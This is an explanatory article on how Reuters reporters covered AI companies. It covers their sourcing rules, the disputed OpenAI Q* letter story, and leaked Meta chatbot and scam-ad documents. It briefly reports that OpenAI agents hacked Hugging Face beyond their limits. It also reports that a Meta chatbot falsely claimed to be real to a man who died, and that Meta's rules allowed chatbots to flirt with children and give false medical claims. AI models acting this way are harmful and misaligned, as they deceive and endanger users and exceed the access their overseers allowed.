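# The Reuters journalists behind its AI lab reporting and their methods

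## The five reporters and the rules they work under

Reuters is an international news agency owned by Thomson Reuters. Since 2023 it has published a series of stories about matters AI companies had kept private, including a research project at OpenAI and Meta's rules for its chatbots. Five reporters produced much of this coverage: Anna Tong, Krystal Hu, Jeffrey Dastin, Katie Paul and Jeff Horwitz.

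Much of what the five reporters published came from anonymous sources and internal documents inside the companies. The reporters know who their anonymous sources are but do not publish their identities. The documents include memos, policies, presentations and staff posts. For other stories, the reporters tested chatbots themselves or reconstructed what had happened to someone who used one. Readers can rarely question an anonymous source or read a leaked memo in full, so they have to judge the reporting largely by who the reporters are and what Reuters requires of them.

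### The reporters

Anna Tong worked in the technology industry before she covered it. She did user research at Google and helped run a call centre there, according to *Anna Tong*, a profile on the website of the business school INSEAD. She also managed products at start-ups, including the cryptocurrency company Ripple. She joined Reuters in 2023 from the San Francisco Standard, where she was data editor. Chris Roush of the trade site Talking Biz News described her Reuters beat as the metaverse in *Forbes hires Tong to cover artificial intelligence* (2025), but her best-known stories are about OpenAI. In November 2023 she, Dastin and Hu reported on the Q* letter, in which, according to Reuters, OpenAI researchers told the board about an AI discovery before it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Tong left for Forbes in October 2025. She covers AI for its website and magazine, according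 to *Anna Tong*, a profile by the conference organiser HumanX.

Krystal Hu came to AI through covering deals and start-up financing. She had earlier reported on Amazon for Yahoo Finance, and members of Congress cited her investigation of its retail practices, according to HumanX's *Krystal Hu*. At Reuters she first covered mergers and acquisitions, and broke stories on how Elon Musk was financing his bid for Twitter and how the listed shell company linked to Donald Trump's media business had raised capital. Roush's *Reuters names Hu to cover tech financing and VC* (2022) records her move to venture capital and technology financing in September 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and the funding of AI start-ups became one of the largest stories on her beat. People who invest in a private company often learn of its plans before the public does, so contacts among them can help with more than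 reporting valuations. In December 2025 the media database Prowly, in its entry *Krystal Hu*, still listed her as a venture capital and technology investment reporter at Reuters.

Jeffrey Dastin covered Amazon before he turned to Google and AI. His best-known story from the Amazon years, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), described a hiring program that had learned to mark down women's applications. His more recent work includes company announcements, interviews and exclusives. Prowly's *Jeffrey Dastin* (December 2025) lists him as a technology correspondent in San Francisco, with stories on Anthropic's new models, Microsoft's "superintelligence" team and Meta's plan to buy the chip start-up Rivos.

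Katie Paul covered a single company, Meta, at Reuters. Her author page on iTnews, an Australian technology site that runs her stories, goes back to May 2020, when Facebook was settling its remote work policy. The first AI stories on the page are from 2023 and cover Meta's hiring of an AI networking team from the chip maker Graphcore, its release of an AI model for commercial use, and its ban on political advertisers using its generative AI tools. In 2024, she also wrote with Tong about "Strawberry", a later name for OpenAI's Q* project. The newest story on the page, from February 2025, is about company-wide layoffs at Meta.

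Jeff Horwitz joined Reuters in June 2025 in the new post of tech investigations reporter. He came from the Wall Street Journal, where he had led the reporting on the Facebook Files, a 2021 series about what Meta knew of the harm its platforms caused. Roush's *Reuters hires WSJ's Horwitz* (2025) reprints the staff note announcing his appointment. Horwitz had also covered finance and done longer investigations for the Associated Press in Washington, where he broke stories about how Paul Manafort, a former chairman of Trump's campaign, had secretly worked to advance Russian interests. Two months after he joined, Reuters published his story on Meta's chatbot rules. He was still writing for the agency in September 2026.

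### Two desks

Tong, Hu, Dastin and Paul did their AI reporting on the technology side of the newsroom under Kenneth Li, who was still global technology editor in April 2026, according to Roush's *Reuters hires Lee as media editor* (2026). The technology desk competes for exclusives, stories that one news organisation publishes before any other. Many of the agency's clients are traders and investors, for whom news of a takeover or a chip order is most valuable in the first minutes. The Baron's *Handbook of Journalism*, on a website for former Reuters staff, quotes the agency's statement that it values "accuracy, speed and exclusivity". Speed and exclusivity can work against accuracy, because a reporter who waits a day for another source may lose the story to a rival.

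Horwitz works for Reuters' enterprise desk, which produces long investigations and is led by Mike Williams, the global enterprise editor. A reporter there can spend months collecting documents, finding former employees and repeating a test before publishing a story. In January 2026, Williams announced that the desk had hired Mark Schoofs, who had launched the investigative team at BuzzFeed News (Roush, *Reuters hires Schoofs as international investigations editor*, 2026).

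The desks overlap. Horwitz, an investigations reporter, reports to Steve Stecklow on the enterprise side, but he also works closely with Li's team, according to Williams's note. One result is Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026), a news exclusive of the kind the technology desk pursues, which Horwitz wrote with Deepa Seetharaman and Raphael Satter. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, systems that take actions for a user as well as answering questions, had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Two people briefed on the matter" told the reporters that OpenAI was still trying to establish the full extent of what its agents had done.

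Slow reporting is also risky, because a reporter who has spent months on an investigation has a strong interest in confirming what they expected to find. When its journalists pursue a story on their own initiative, Reuters asks them to try to disprove it as well as prove it.

### How a Reuters story spreads

Most people who read a Reuters story read it somewhere other than a Reuters site. Client outlets are allowed to reprint the agency's copy, and do so quickly. The Malaysian newspaper The Star posted the story about OpenAI's agents at 7:51 a.m. on a Saturday, local time, when it was still Friday afternoon in San Francisco.

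Reuters' brand attribution guidelines require clients to credit the agency clearly and prominently when they reproduce a "substantial part" of an item. The term covers text that a client runs unchanged or with only insubstantial changes. In practice the credit can be easy to miss. The iTnews author page for Paul lists about twenty of her stories without naming Reuters, so a reader could well take her for one of the site's staff.

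Five websites with the same account of a meeting at OpenAI may all have reprinted one Reuters story, which may rest on two people, so a claim can look better supported than it is. The copies can also differ, because an agency publishes a short first version and then sends out fuller ones as the company answers or the reporters learn more. A client that took the first version may never replace it, so the story stays online without the company's reply or with a detail that Reuters has since changed.

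Corrections run into the same difficulty. Reuters' *Criteria 6.5*, a description of its procedure on the website of the International Fact-Checking Network, sets out three steps:

- A correction deals with errors that matter to readers or investors, such as a wrong number, a wrong name or a code that ties the news to the wrong company.
- A refile repairs misspellings and dropped words, which would not affect anyone's understanding of the news or an investment decision.
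- A withdrawal, which journalists call a "kill", removes a story so badly flawed that no ordinary correction could save it.

Staff who are unsure whether to issue a correction or a refile should choose the correction, which is more visible. Reuters can send a correction to every client, but a client's reprint changes only when the client changes it, so Reuters' own latest version is the one to consult when a sentence in an old story is disputed.

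### Anonymous sources

Reuters sets out its main rules in *Standards & Values*, part of its journalism handbook. It prefers named sources, who answer for what they say, and tells reporters to press people to go on the record. It permits unnamed sources "where necessary", when they have information of market or public interest that nobody will give on the record. In an older edition, Reuters (2015) told its staff that "anonymous sources are the weakest sources", a line that is not in the newer section on sourcing.

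Reuters sets no fixed number of sources for a story, but it prefers two or more to one. Reporters should weigh each unnamed source's track record, position and motive. In exceptional cases, Reuters will publish a story based on a single anonymous source if the information is credible and comes from a trusted person with direct knowledge of the situation, and if the story gets special authorisation. Reporters may not write "sources" when they have only one.

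Reuters explicitly requires direct knowledge only when a story relies on a single source. A reporter with two or three sources has more latitude and may use people who heard about an event from colleagues. If two sources heard the same account from the same colleague, they are weaker confirmation than two independent sources. The wording of an attribution sometimes shows whether a source has direct knowledge. A person "who attended the meeting" was there, while someone "briefed on the matter" heard about it from someone else.

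Reuters regards a source's agreement as one with the agency, not with the reporter alone. A supervisor with legitimate editorial grounds may ask who the source is, but need not do so for every story. If asked, the reporter must answer, and both must then protect the name. Thomson Reuters normally requests the name, title and employer of anyone a journalist takes to lunch, but reporters may leave confidential sources' names off their expense claims. Gail Gove, the chief counsel for Reuters News, confirmed this "narrow exception" in a 2016 note to senior staff, according to The Baron's *Promises to confidential sources sacrosanct says Reuters but stick to expenses policy* (2016).

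Under these rules, "a person familiar with the matter" has a fairly definite meaning. The reporter knows who the person is, has judged that they are in a position to know, and can name them to an editor. Reuters accepts responsibility for the accuracy of what it prints. The person may not work at the company or have taken part in the events, and may have a stake in the outcome. Reuters wants reporters to describe unnamed sources in as much detail as they can, so a description this bare often means that more detail would have pointed to the person.

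Before publication, reporters send the company questions, known as a request for comment, so that it can confirm, deny or explain. "Seek fair comment" is among the ten hallmarks Reuters sets for its journalists. Companies and sources may not vet the story. A reporter may go back to a source to verify a quotation or a fact, but must not let the source use the call to withdraw or soften what they said.

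### Documents and deception

"Seen by Reuters" means that the agency's reporters have read the document themselves. If a source has only told them what is in it, the attribution should make that clear, and the reader then depends on the source's memory and choice of passages. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether the reporters have a copy or were shown a few pages on a phone, or how they established that the document was genuine. Reuters does forbid them to use online material whose origin they cannot verify. If the company confirms the document when asked for comment, that settles whether it is genuine.

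Reuters limits how its journalists may obtain such material. They may not pay for information. Its guidance on online reporting (Reuters, 2012) allowed them to use anything publicly available on the web, including pages a company would rather nobody noticed, but ruled out breaking passwords or other security. These limits apply to what the reporter does. A reporter who receives a memo from an employee has not broken any security, even though the employee may be breaching a contract with the company.

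Reuters journalists may not pose as anything other than journalists. If someone makes a wrong assumption about who they are, they may in some circumstances leave it uncorrected, as long as they identify themselves when asked directly. The rule was clearly written for dealings with people, and how it applies to a reporter who opens an account and types to a chatbot as an ordinary customer is a matter of judgement.

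### Independence, and the contract with Meta

The Trust Principles, which date from 1941, rank above the handbook and commit the agency to integrity, independence and freedom from bias. A separate body, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, has a board of trustees to safeguard them. Reuters journalists may not write a story to help win a sales contract or change their coverage of a company to suit the commercial interests of Reuters or its parent. Reuters acknowledges that many of its customers are also its sources or the subjects of its news.

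Meta is one of them. In October 2024 it signed a multi-year agreement to use Reuters news in its chatbot, Meta AI. Roush describes the deal in *Reuters strikes AI deal with Facebook*, drawing on a report by Sara Fischer of Axios. When users in the United States ask about current events, the chatbot can draw on Reuters stories, which it cites and links to. An unnamed source told Fischer that Meta pays for this, but didn't say how much. It was unclear whether Meta was also allowed to use the stories to train Llama, its family of language models.

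Reuters thus earns money from Meta, which Paul covered and Horwitz investigates. This gives the business a conflict of interest, which the rules try to keep from affecting the reporters. The contract did not prevent at least one damaging investigation of Meta, the story on its chatbot rules, which Reuters published less than a year after the contract began.

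## Stories from anonymous sources, above all the OpenAI letter about Q*

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and by late on 21 November Altman had his job back. The next evening Reuters published a story by Tong, Dastin and Hu that seemed to explain why the board had dismissed him.

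### What the story rested on

In its fullest version, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) contains four main claims, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- OpenAI had a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a model that could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students. Some staff thought it could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. This came from one person, and Reuters could not verify what the model could do.
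- According to two people familiar with the matter, several researchers wrote to the board about a discovery they considered a possible danger to humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond to requests for comment.
- The letter was one factor in a longer list of grievances that led the board to dismiss Altman. The same two people were the source.
- After Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged both Q* and the letter in an internal message. One of the two people said so. A spokesperson replied that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

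Reuters was open about most of these gaps, but readers could not tell whether either source had read the letter. The two did not specify which safety concerns it raised, which may mean they were being careful or had only heard about the letter. Because it had two sources, Reuters did not have to insist on direct knowledge.

Murati's message may not be the confirmation from OpenAI that it appears to be. Reuters would have asked the company about Q* and a letter before publishing. If Murati was then telling staff what the press was about to report, she would have mentioned both whether or not the letter was real. In that case her message would have reflected Reuters' own questions, and a source who passed it on would not have been independently confirming the story.

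### How the wording changed

Reuters kept revising the story after publishing it, and outlets that reprinted it at different times preserved different versions. The Indian broadcaster NDTV has an early one, the Jerusalem Post has a middle one, and Pakistan's Express Tribune has a later one.

| Version | The letter's part in the dismissal | What staff heard |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, on NDTV | "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman" | Murati told them the letter "precipitated the board's actions" |
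| Reuters, in the Jerusalem Post | "a key development ahead of the board's ouster of Altman" | Murati mentioned Q* and said the board had received a letter before the weekend's events |
| Reuters, in the Express Tribune | one of the "key developments before the board's ouster" | OpenAI acknowledged Q* and a letter in an internal message |

The first version says that the letter helped cause the dismissal and that a senior executive agreed. The later wording mostly says only that the letter came before the dismissal. But all three versions include the sentence calling the letter one factor among a longer list, so Reuters never withdrew the claim that it had mattered.

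The headline seems to have changed too. The story's web address still contains the words "was precipitated by letter", but the Malaysian paper The Star ran the Reuters story under the headline *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*. None of the three copies carries a correction notice, though the middle one mentions that the spokesperson commented after publication.

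### The project was real

The Information, a technology news site, reported on Q* the same night as Reuters. Its report covered the project but not the letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. Two people familiar with the project then confirmed to Karen Hao of The Atlantic that OpenAI had applied the algorithm to maths problems, but they doubted that it was enough of a breakthrough to cause existential dread. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* a week after his return, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak", which suggests that the story was not made up.

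The best evidence came from Reuters itself. In July 2024 Tong and Paul reported that OpenAI was developing reasoning technology code-named Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. This time Reuters had seen an internal document, which described a plan for models to search the internet and do research on their own. A person familiar with the matter called the plan a work in progress, and two others said they had watched demonstrations of what OpenAI staff told them was Q*. OpenAI's spokesperson did not address Strawberry directly and said that research into new capabilities was common practice in the industry.

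Two months later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, confirmed publicly that o1 was Strawberry. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The person who told Reuters in 2023 that grade-school sums had made researchers "very optimistic" was describing a real project, and the optimism was justified. That makes the source more credible about the research, but not necessarily about what reached the board.

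### Whether anyone wrote or received a letter

The first denial appeared within hours, in The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023). One person familiar with the matter said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. The Verge also wrote that OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, had "refuted" the account of Murati's message, but Bolton said only that Murati had not commented on the accuracy of the reports, which leaves open whether they were accurate.

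A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people "familiar with the board's thinking" who supported the denial and said it wasn't clear that anyone had written a letter.

Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’*, a blog post from the first days of the dispute, compared The Verge's one source with Reuters' two. The number of sources matters less than what each was in a position to know. People close to the directors could find out whether a letter had arrived, while two people familiar with "the matter" might both have heard about it from the same colleague. The people around the board also had little reason to deny a real letter, because the directors were under heavy criticism for failing to explain themselves and a warning about a danger to humanity would have given them an explanation.

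Still, "the board" is a loose term, because its members did not all see the same documents. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a director and was closely involved in the research behind Q*, so a letter meant for the board could have reached only him. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he described sending a 52-page memo about Altman to the three independent directors but not to the rest of the board. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak.

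It is also possible, though this is only conjecture, that employees heard a senior scientist had sent the directors an alarming document and assumed it was about his science. Sutskever's memo was about Altman's conduct, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

The supposed authors' silence was weak evidence at first, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It has counted for more since May 2024, when OpenAI released former employees from those terms. No copy of the letter is known to have surfaced, even after the court in Musk's case unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. Some researchers may well have put their worries in writing, but the board as a whole probably did not receive a letter like the one Reuters described.

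### Whether it mattered

The evidence that the letter did not matter is much stronger, because it comes from named people, some of them under oath. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI while Altman was out, had said before the Reuters story that the board did not act over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, who voted for the dismissal as a director, wrote when she resigned that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In December 2023 she said the decision was about a lack of trust, according to Fortune (2023). *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that in a May 2024 podcast interview she disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She complained that Altman had withheld information and sometimes lied, and said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

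The directors who replaced her agreed, citing in Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) a review which found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns over the pace of AI development. The new board was defending the company, and not everyone trusted the review. Shivon Zilis, a former director close to Musk, testified at the 2026 trial that she believed the law firm behind it had not told the public what really happened, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. But neither Toner nor her successors gave a breakthrough as the reason, though they disagreed about almost everything else.

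Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, went into more detail in her deposition. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published the exchange, in which she confirmed six incidents that had counted against him:

- He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to its GPT-4 model.
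- He did not disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without a safety review.
- He did not tell the board before ChatGPT came out.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He said, wrongly, that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review.

A lawyer put each item to McCauley and she agreed to it, so the list reflects what the lawyer chose to ask. But Musk had alleged in an earlier complaint that a breakthrough was partly behind the dismissal, so his lawyers had a strong reason to produce the letter if they could find it. At the trial Toner again described a pattern of behaviour and "no one single cause", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

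The letter therefore almost certainly played little or no part in the dismissal. Another grievance that Reuters' sources listed, "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences", is better supported, since three of McCauley's six incidents were about whether OpenAI's models had gone through safety review.

### How the claim travelled

Other outlets quickly dropped the qualifications. The Indian newspaper Business Standard ran the article by Tong, Dastin and Hu under the headline *OpenAI staff warned of 'dangerous' AI tool*, which continued "Sam Altman was fired next day". The Reuters text gives no date for the letter and says only that Altman gave a speech the day before his dismissal. Hetzner (2023) wrote in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that Murati had acknowledged a letter sent "by the board", whereas Reuters had reported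 a letter sent to the board. Two days later, Fortune (2023) stated as fact that OpenAI had acknowledged Q* in an internal email, a claim Reuters had attributed to one person.

By February 2024 the story was part of a lawsuit. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) cites Reuters on the letter and alleges, with news reports as support, that the dismissal was "due in part to OpenAI's breakthrough in realizing AGI". The complaint is not separate evidence for the story because it relies on the same two unnamed people. Musk's later federal case ended in May 2026, when the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

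Members of Congress used the story more cautiously. In August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about protection for whistleblowers. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2024), cites the Reuters story in its footnotes but mentions only the concerns about commercialising advances too early, leaving out Q* and the researchers' warning. Warren and Trahan wrote that the board had acted "based in part on" those concerns, but a reader would have had to follow the footnote to learn that the claim came from anonymous sources.

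### Stories that events could check

Dastin's 2018 story on Amazon's recruiting tool also relied on unnamed sources, but it had five, all familiar with the effort. They said Amazon had trained the program on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited out those terms but could not be sure the program wouldn't find other ways to discriminate, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team.

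Amazon replied that its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". The sources had said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations, or that the program was biased. With the Q* letter, by contrast, other people contradicted the story's central claim within hours.

Hu's stories about deals are easier to check, because a funding round eventually closes. In September 2024 she and Kenrick Cai reported that OpenAI was raising $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. In early October the company announced $6.6 billion at $157 billion. In February 2025 Hu and colleagues reported that Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's new company, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $20 billion. Two months later it raised money at $32 billion, which was consistent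 with "at least" but well above the reported figure.

The two reporters' exclusive on OpenAI's restructuring, also from September 2024, has a more mixed record. Their sources described a plan to turn the core business into a for-profit benefit corporation. The non-profit would keep a minority stake but lose control, and Altman would receive shares for the first time. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the business became a benefit corporation and the non-profit held a stake of about 26%. But the company had decided that May to leave the non-profit in control, and Altman received no shares.

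The sources may still have been right at the time. Hu and Cai had written that lawyers and shareholders were still working on the plan, and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, confirmed that the board had discussed giving Altman equity. A plan can change after it is accurately reported, especially when publication gives opponents time to organise.

### The argument over anonymity

Critics of anonymous sourcing object that readers can't see what a source wants. Someone who leaks a valuation may be trying to raise it, and someone who describes a frightening discovery may be promoting their own project. An anonymous source also faces no public consequences for being wrong. In the dispute over the letter, for example, Reuters, The Verge and The Messenger each quoted people they would not name, which left readers with almost no way to choose between their accounts. Resolving much of the dispute took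 named statements and sworn testimony.

Warnings are especially hard to assess. When current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about the technology's dangers in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that sceptics would see it as another dire warning without compelling evidence. The Q* story was open to the same objection, since nobody produced a copy of the letter it described.

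The case for anonymity is that much of this information would otherwise stay inside the companies. OpenAI's exit agreements made it expensive to speak openly. Hetzner reported that Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he had to keep even the agreement secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his shares to avoid being bound. Few people can afford that, and current staff also risk their jobs. Even Sutskever, a co-founder and director, said in *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* that he kept his memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear".

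Naming a source does not remove the motive either. Toner had lost a boardroom fight, and Hetzner noted that readers could put her criticism of Altman down to sour grapes. But a name allows further questioning. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever where the claims in his memo came from, he said that several had come from Murati alone and that he had not checked them with the other people involved. He said that it hadn't occurred to him to do so, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A reporter can put the same questions to an anonymous source, and an editor can ask the reporter for the answers, but readers have to trust that this happened.

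## Stories from internal documents, above all Meta's chatbot rules

A company can dispute an unnamed employee's account more easily than a document its own staff wrote. Horwitz learned to report from internal documents on the Wall Street Journal's Facebook Files in 2021.

### The Facebook Files

When Horwitz asked Facebook in 2019 how its recommendation system worked, the company answered "Absolutely not", according to Harvard Magazine. He tried its employees instead, sending LinkedIn messages to dozens of them in late 2020 in the hope that one or two would reply, according to Stelter's *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for ‘The Facebook Files’*. Nobody replied for a month. Then in December Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team, which dealt with election interference, and the same day Horwitz heard from Frances Haugen, a product manager.

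Haugen "vetted the hell out of me," Horwitz said. They went for a walk in the hills near Oakland, and she suggested he call her "Sean". Haugen later said she had "auditioned" him and chose him partly because he was "less sensationalistic" than other reporters she could have picked, according to Roush (2021), in *How the Facebook whistleblower vetted a WSJ reporter*. She also liked his earlier work on Facebook's role in spreading violent Hindu nationalism in India.

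The Journal worked from screenshots of more than 20,000 internal documents, most of them from Haugen. They included Facebook's own research on Instagram and the mental health of teenage girls. Haugen gave up her anonymity and testified to Congress that October. Aaron Sorkin's film about the leak, *The Social Reckoning*, came out in October 2026 with Jeremy Allen White as Horwitz, according to Rotten Tomatoes.

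Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice president of global affairs, replied for the company. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the paper of "cherry-picking selective quotes from individual pieces of leaked material". He denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research, and argued that a company may turn down a researcher's proposal because the fix would do more harm than good. He also complained that the Journal had left out a fall of about 50% in vaccine hesitancy among Facebook's American users since January. But hesitancy could have fallen for reasons unrelated to Facebook, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the company handled misinformation.

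Facebook had a better case when it said the Instagram research could not establish cause and effect. "They are totally correct," Horwitz conceded at a Harvard event in November 2021, but added that the research was "the company's best understanding of reality" (Harvard Gazette, *Exploring the dark, puzzling inner workings of Facebook*). A leaked study is therefore much better evidence of what a company believed than of whether it was right.

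### What the chatbot rules allowed

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published Horwitz's story on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rulebook for its chatbots. The full text is on the Pulitzer Prizes' award page, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The rulebook ran to more than 200 pages, and staff and contractors used it to decide which answers to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

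Meta's chatbot rules noted that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The rules set the outer limit of what a chatbot could do, and in several places that limit was surprisingly permissive.

| Subject | Allowed | Ruled out | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | "Romantic or sensual" conversation, and remarks on a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Removed the permission for romantic conversation |
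| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people" | Hate speech in general | No comment |
| Medicine | Telling someone that "healing quartz crystals" are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer | Definitive advice in words such as "I recommend" | Left permission for false information in place |
| Public figures | A false story about a British royal's sexual health, with a disclaimer | Nude images of the singer Taylor Swift | No comment |
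| Violence | Images of someone punching or kicking an adult | Death or gore | No comment |

Meta's chatbot rules sometimes included reasons. They called the claim about treatment with quartz crystals "obviously incorrect" but allowed it because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". The rules therefore gave trainers no grounds to reject the answer, though they did not endorse the treatment.

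The passages on children are harder to explain in this way, because whoever wrote them had considered where to set the limit and ruled out describing younger children as sexually desirable. One accepted example concerned an eight-year-old, although Meta's chatbots were supposed to be open only to users aged 13 and over.

### What Meta conceded

Reuters asked Meta about passages from the document in early August, before publication. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had since removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on them inconsistently.

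Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters raised. It still let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults. It declined to give Reuters the updated rulebook, so the company's statement was the only evidence readers had of the removals.

It is hard to accept that rules approved by three departments were "erroneous". Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the rules fitted the company's emphasis on increasing chatbot use. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that. In Meta's defence, the people who approved the 200-page document may not have read every example, and Stone said separate policies prohibited sexual role play between adults and minors. The examples may have contradicted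 those policies, but they were in the document that trainers used, and Meta removed them only after a reporter asked.

A rulebook also can't establish how often chatbots behaved as it allowed. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Horwitz's document added evidence that people at Meta had approved some of this behaviour in writing, which made it much harder to treat the earlier examples as accidents. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" on how AI systems can be expected to behave, and wished that AI companies would be more open about them.

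On the same day, Reuters published a companion story by Horwitz about Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real.

### The political response

Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation of Meta the day after the story. On 8 September Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg, repeating his 2023 request to keep everyone under 18 away from the company's chatbots. Markey (2025) also requested a copy of the rulebook and asked how staff added and approved examples, and whether Meta used the rulebook in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The answers would have helped to establish how far the rules affected the chatbots.

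Reuters' request for comment prompted Meta to remove the passages on children, and Meta told Reuters about the removal before the report was published. Markey was therefore wrong to write that Meta had not revised the rules until the report made them public.

Meta went further at the end of August 2025, when it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version. California's law on companion chatbots took effect that month. Among other things, it requires operators to regularly remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI. State legislators had introduced the bill before the Reuters story, so the story didn't prompt it, though it may have made the bill easier to pass.

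### The scam-advertising documents

In November 2025 Horwitz began a series on fraudulent advertising, drawing on four years of Meta's internal documents. Late in 2024 the company had projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, including medical products. Its staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta put its yearly revenue from those ads at about $7 billion.

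Stone objected that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta had later found a lower figure because the estimate had counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give Reuters the lower figure.

The objection may well be right, but nobody outside Meta can tell whether the true share was 9% or 2%. Executives also took the estimate seriously enough to plan with it, aiming to reduce the share from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 6% a year later. These targets make it hard to dismiss the estimate as a calculation nobody relied on, but they don't prove it was accurate, because a measure that counts too much can still be useful for tracking a trend.

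According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone also disputed this account, saying the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge had written, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The manager's words are better evidence than the company's later description, at least of how the team understood its instructions.

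Horwitz included material favorable to Meta, such as its targets for reducing scams and managers' messages congratulating staff on their progress. He also looked for evidence outside the documents. An employee had circulated reports on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints that week. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta took them down after Reuters pointed them out. For a later story, Horwitz bought test advertisements himself.

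Zuckerberg's role is less certain. Horwitz and Engen Tham, a Reuters correspondent in Shanghai, reported in December that Meta had set up a team to fight fraud by Chinese advertisers. The team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. In a late 2024 document, staff attributed a pause in the team's work to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

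Reuters acknowledged that it could not learn exactly what Zuckerberg had done. After publication, it added Stone's statement that Zuckerberg had not ordered the team's disbanding and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. The document's phrase "follow-up from Zuck" is compatible with both accounts, because the employee who wrote it may have heard the instruction from a manager, who may have heard it from someone else.

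Reuters made two corrections to the series, neither of which affected the findings. It had given the wrong year for a former Facebook manager's departure and the wrong first name for a Japanese legislator.

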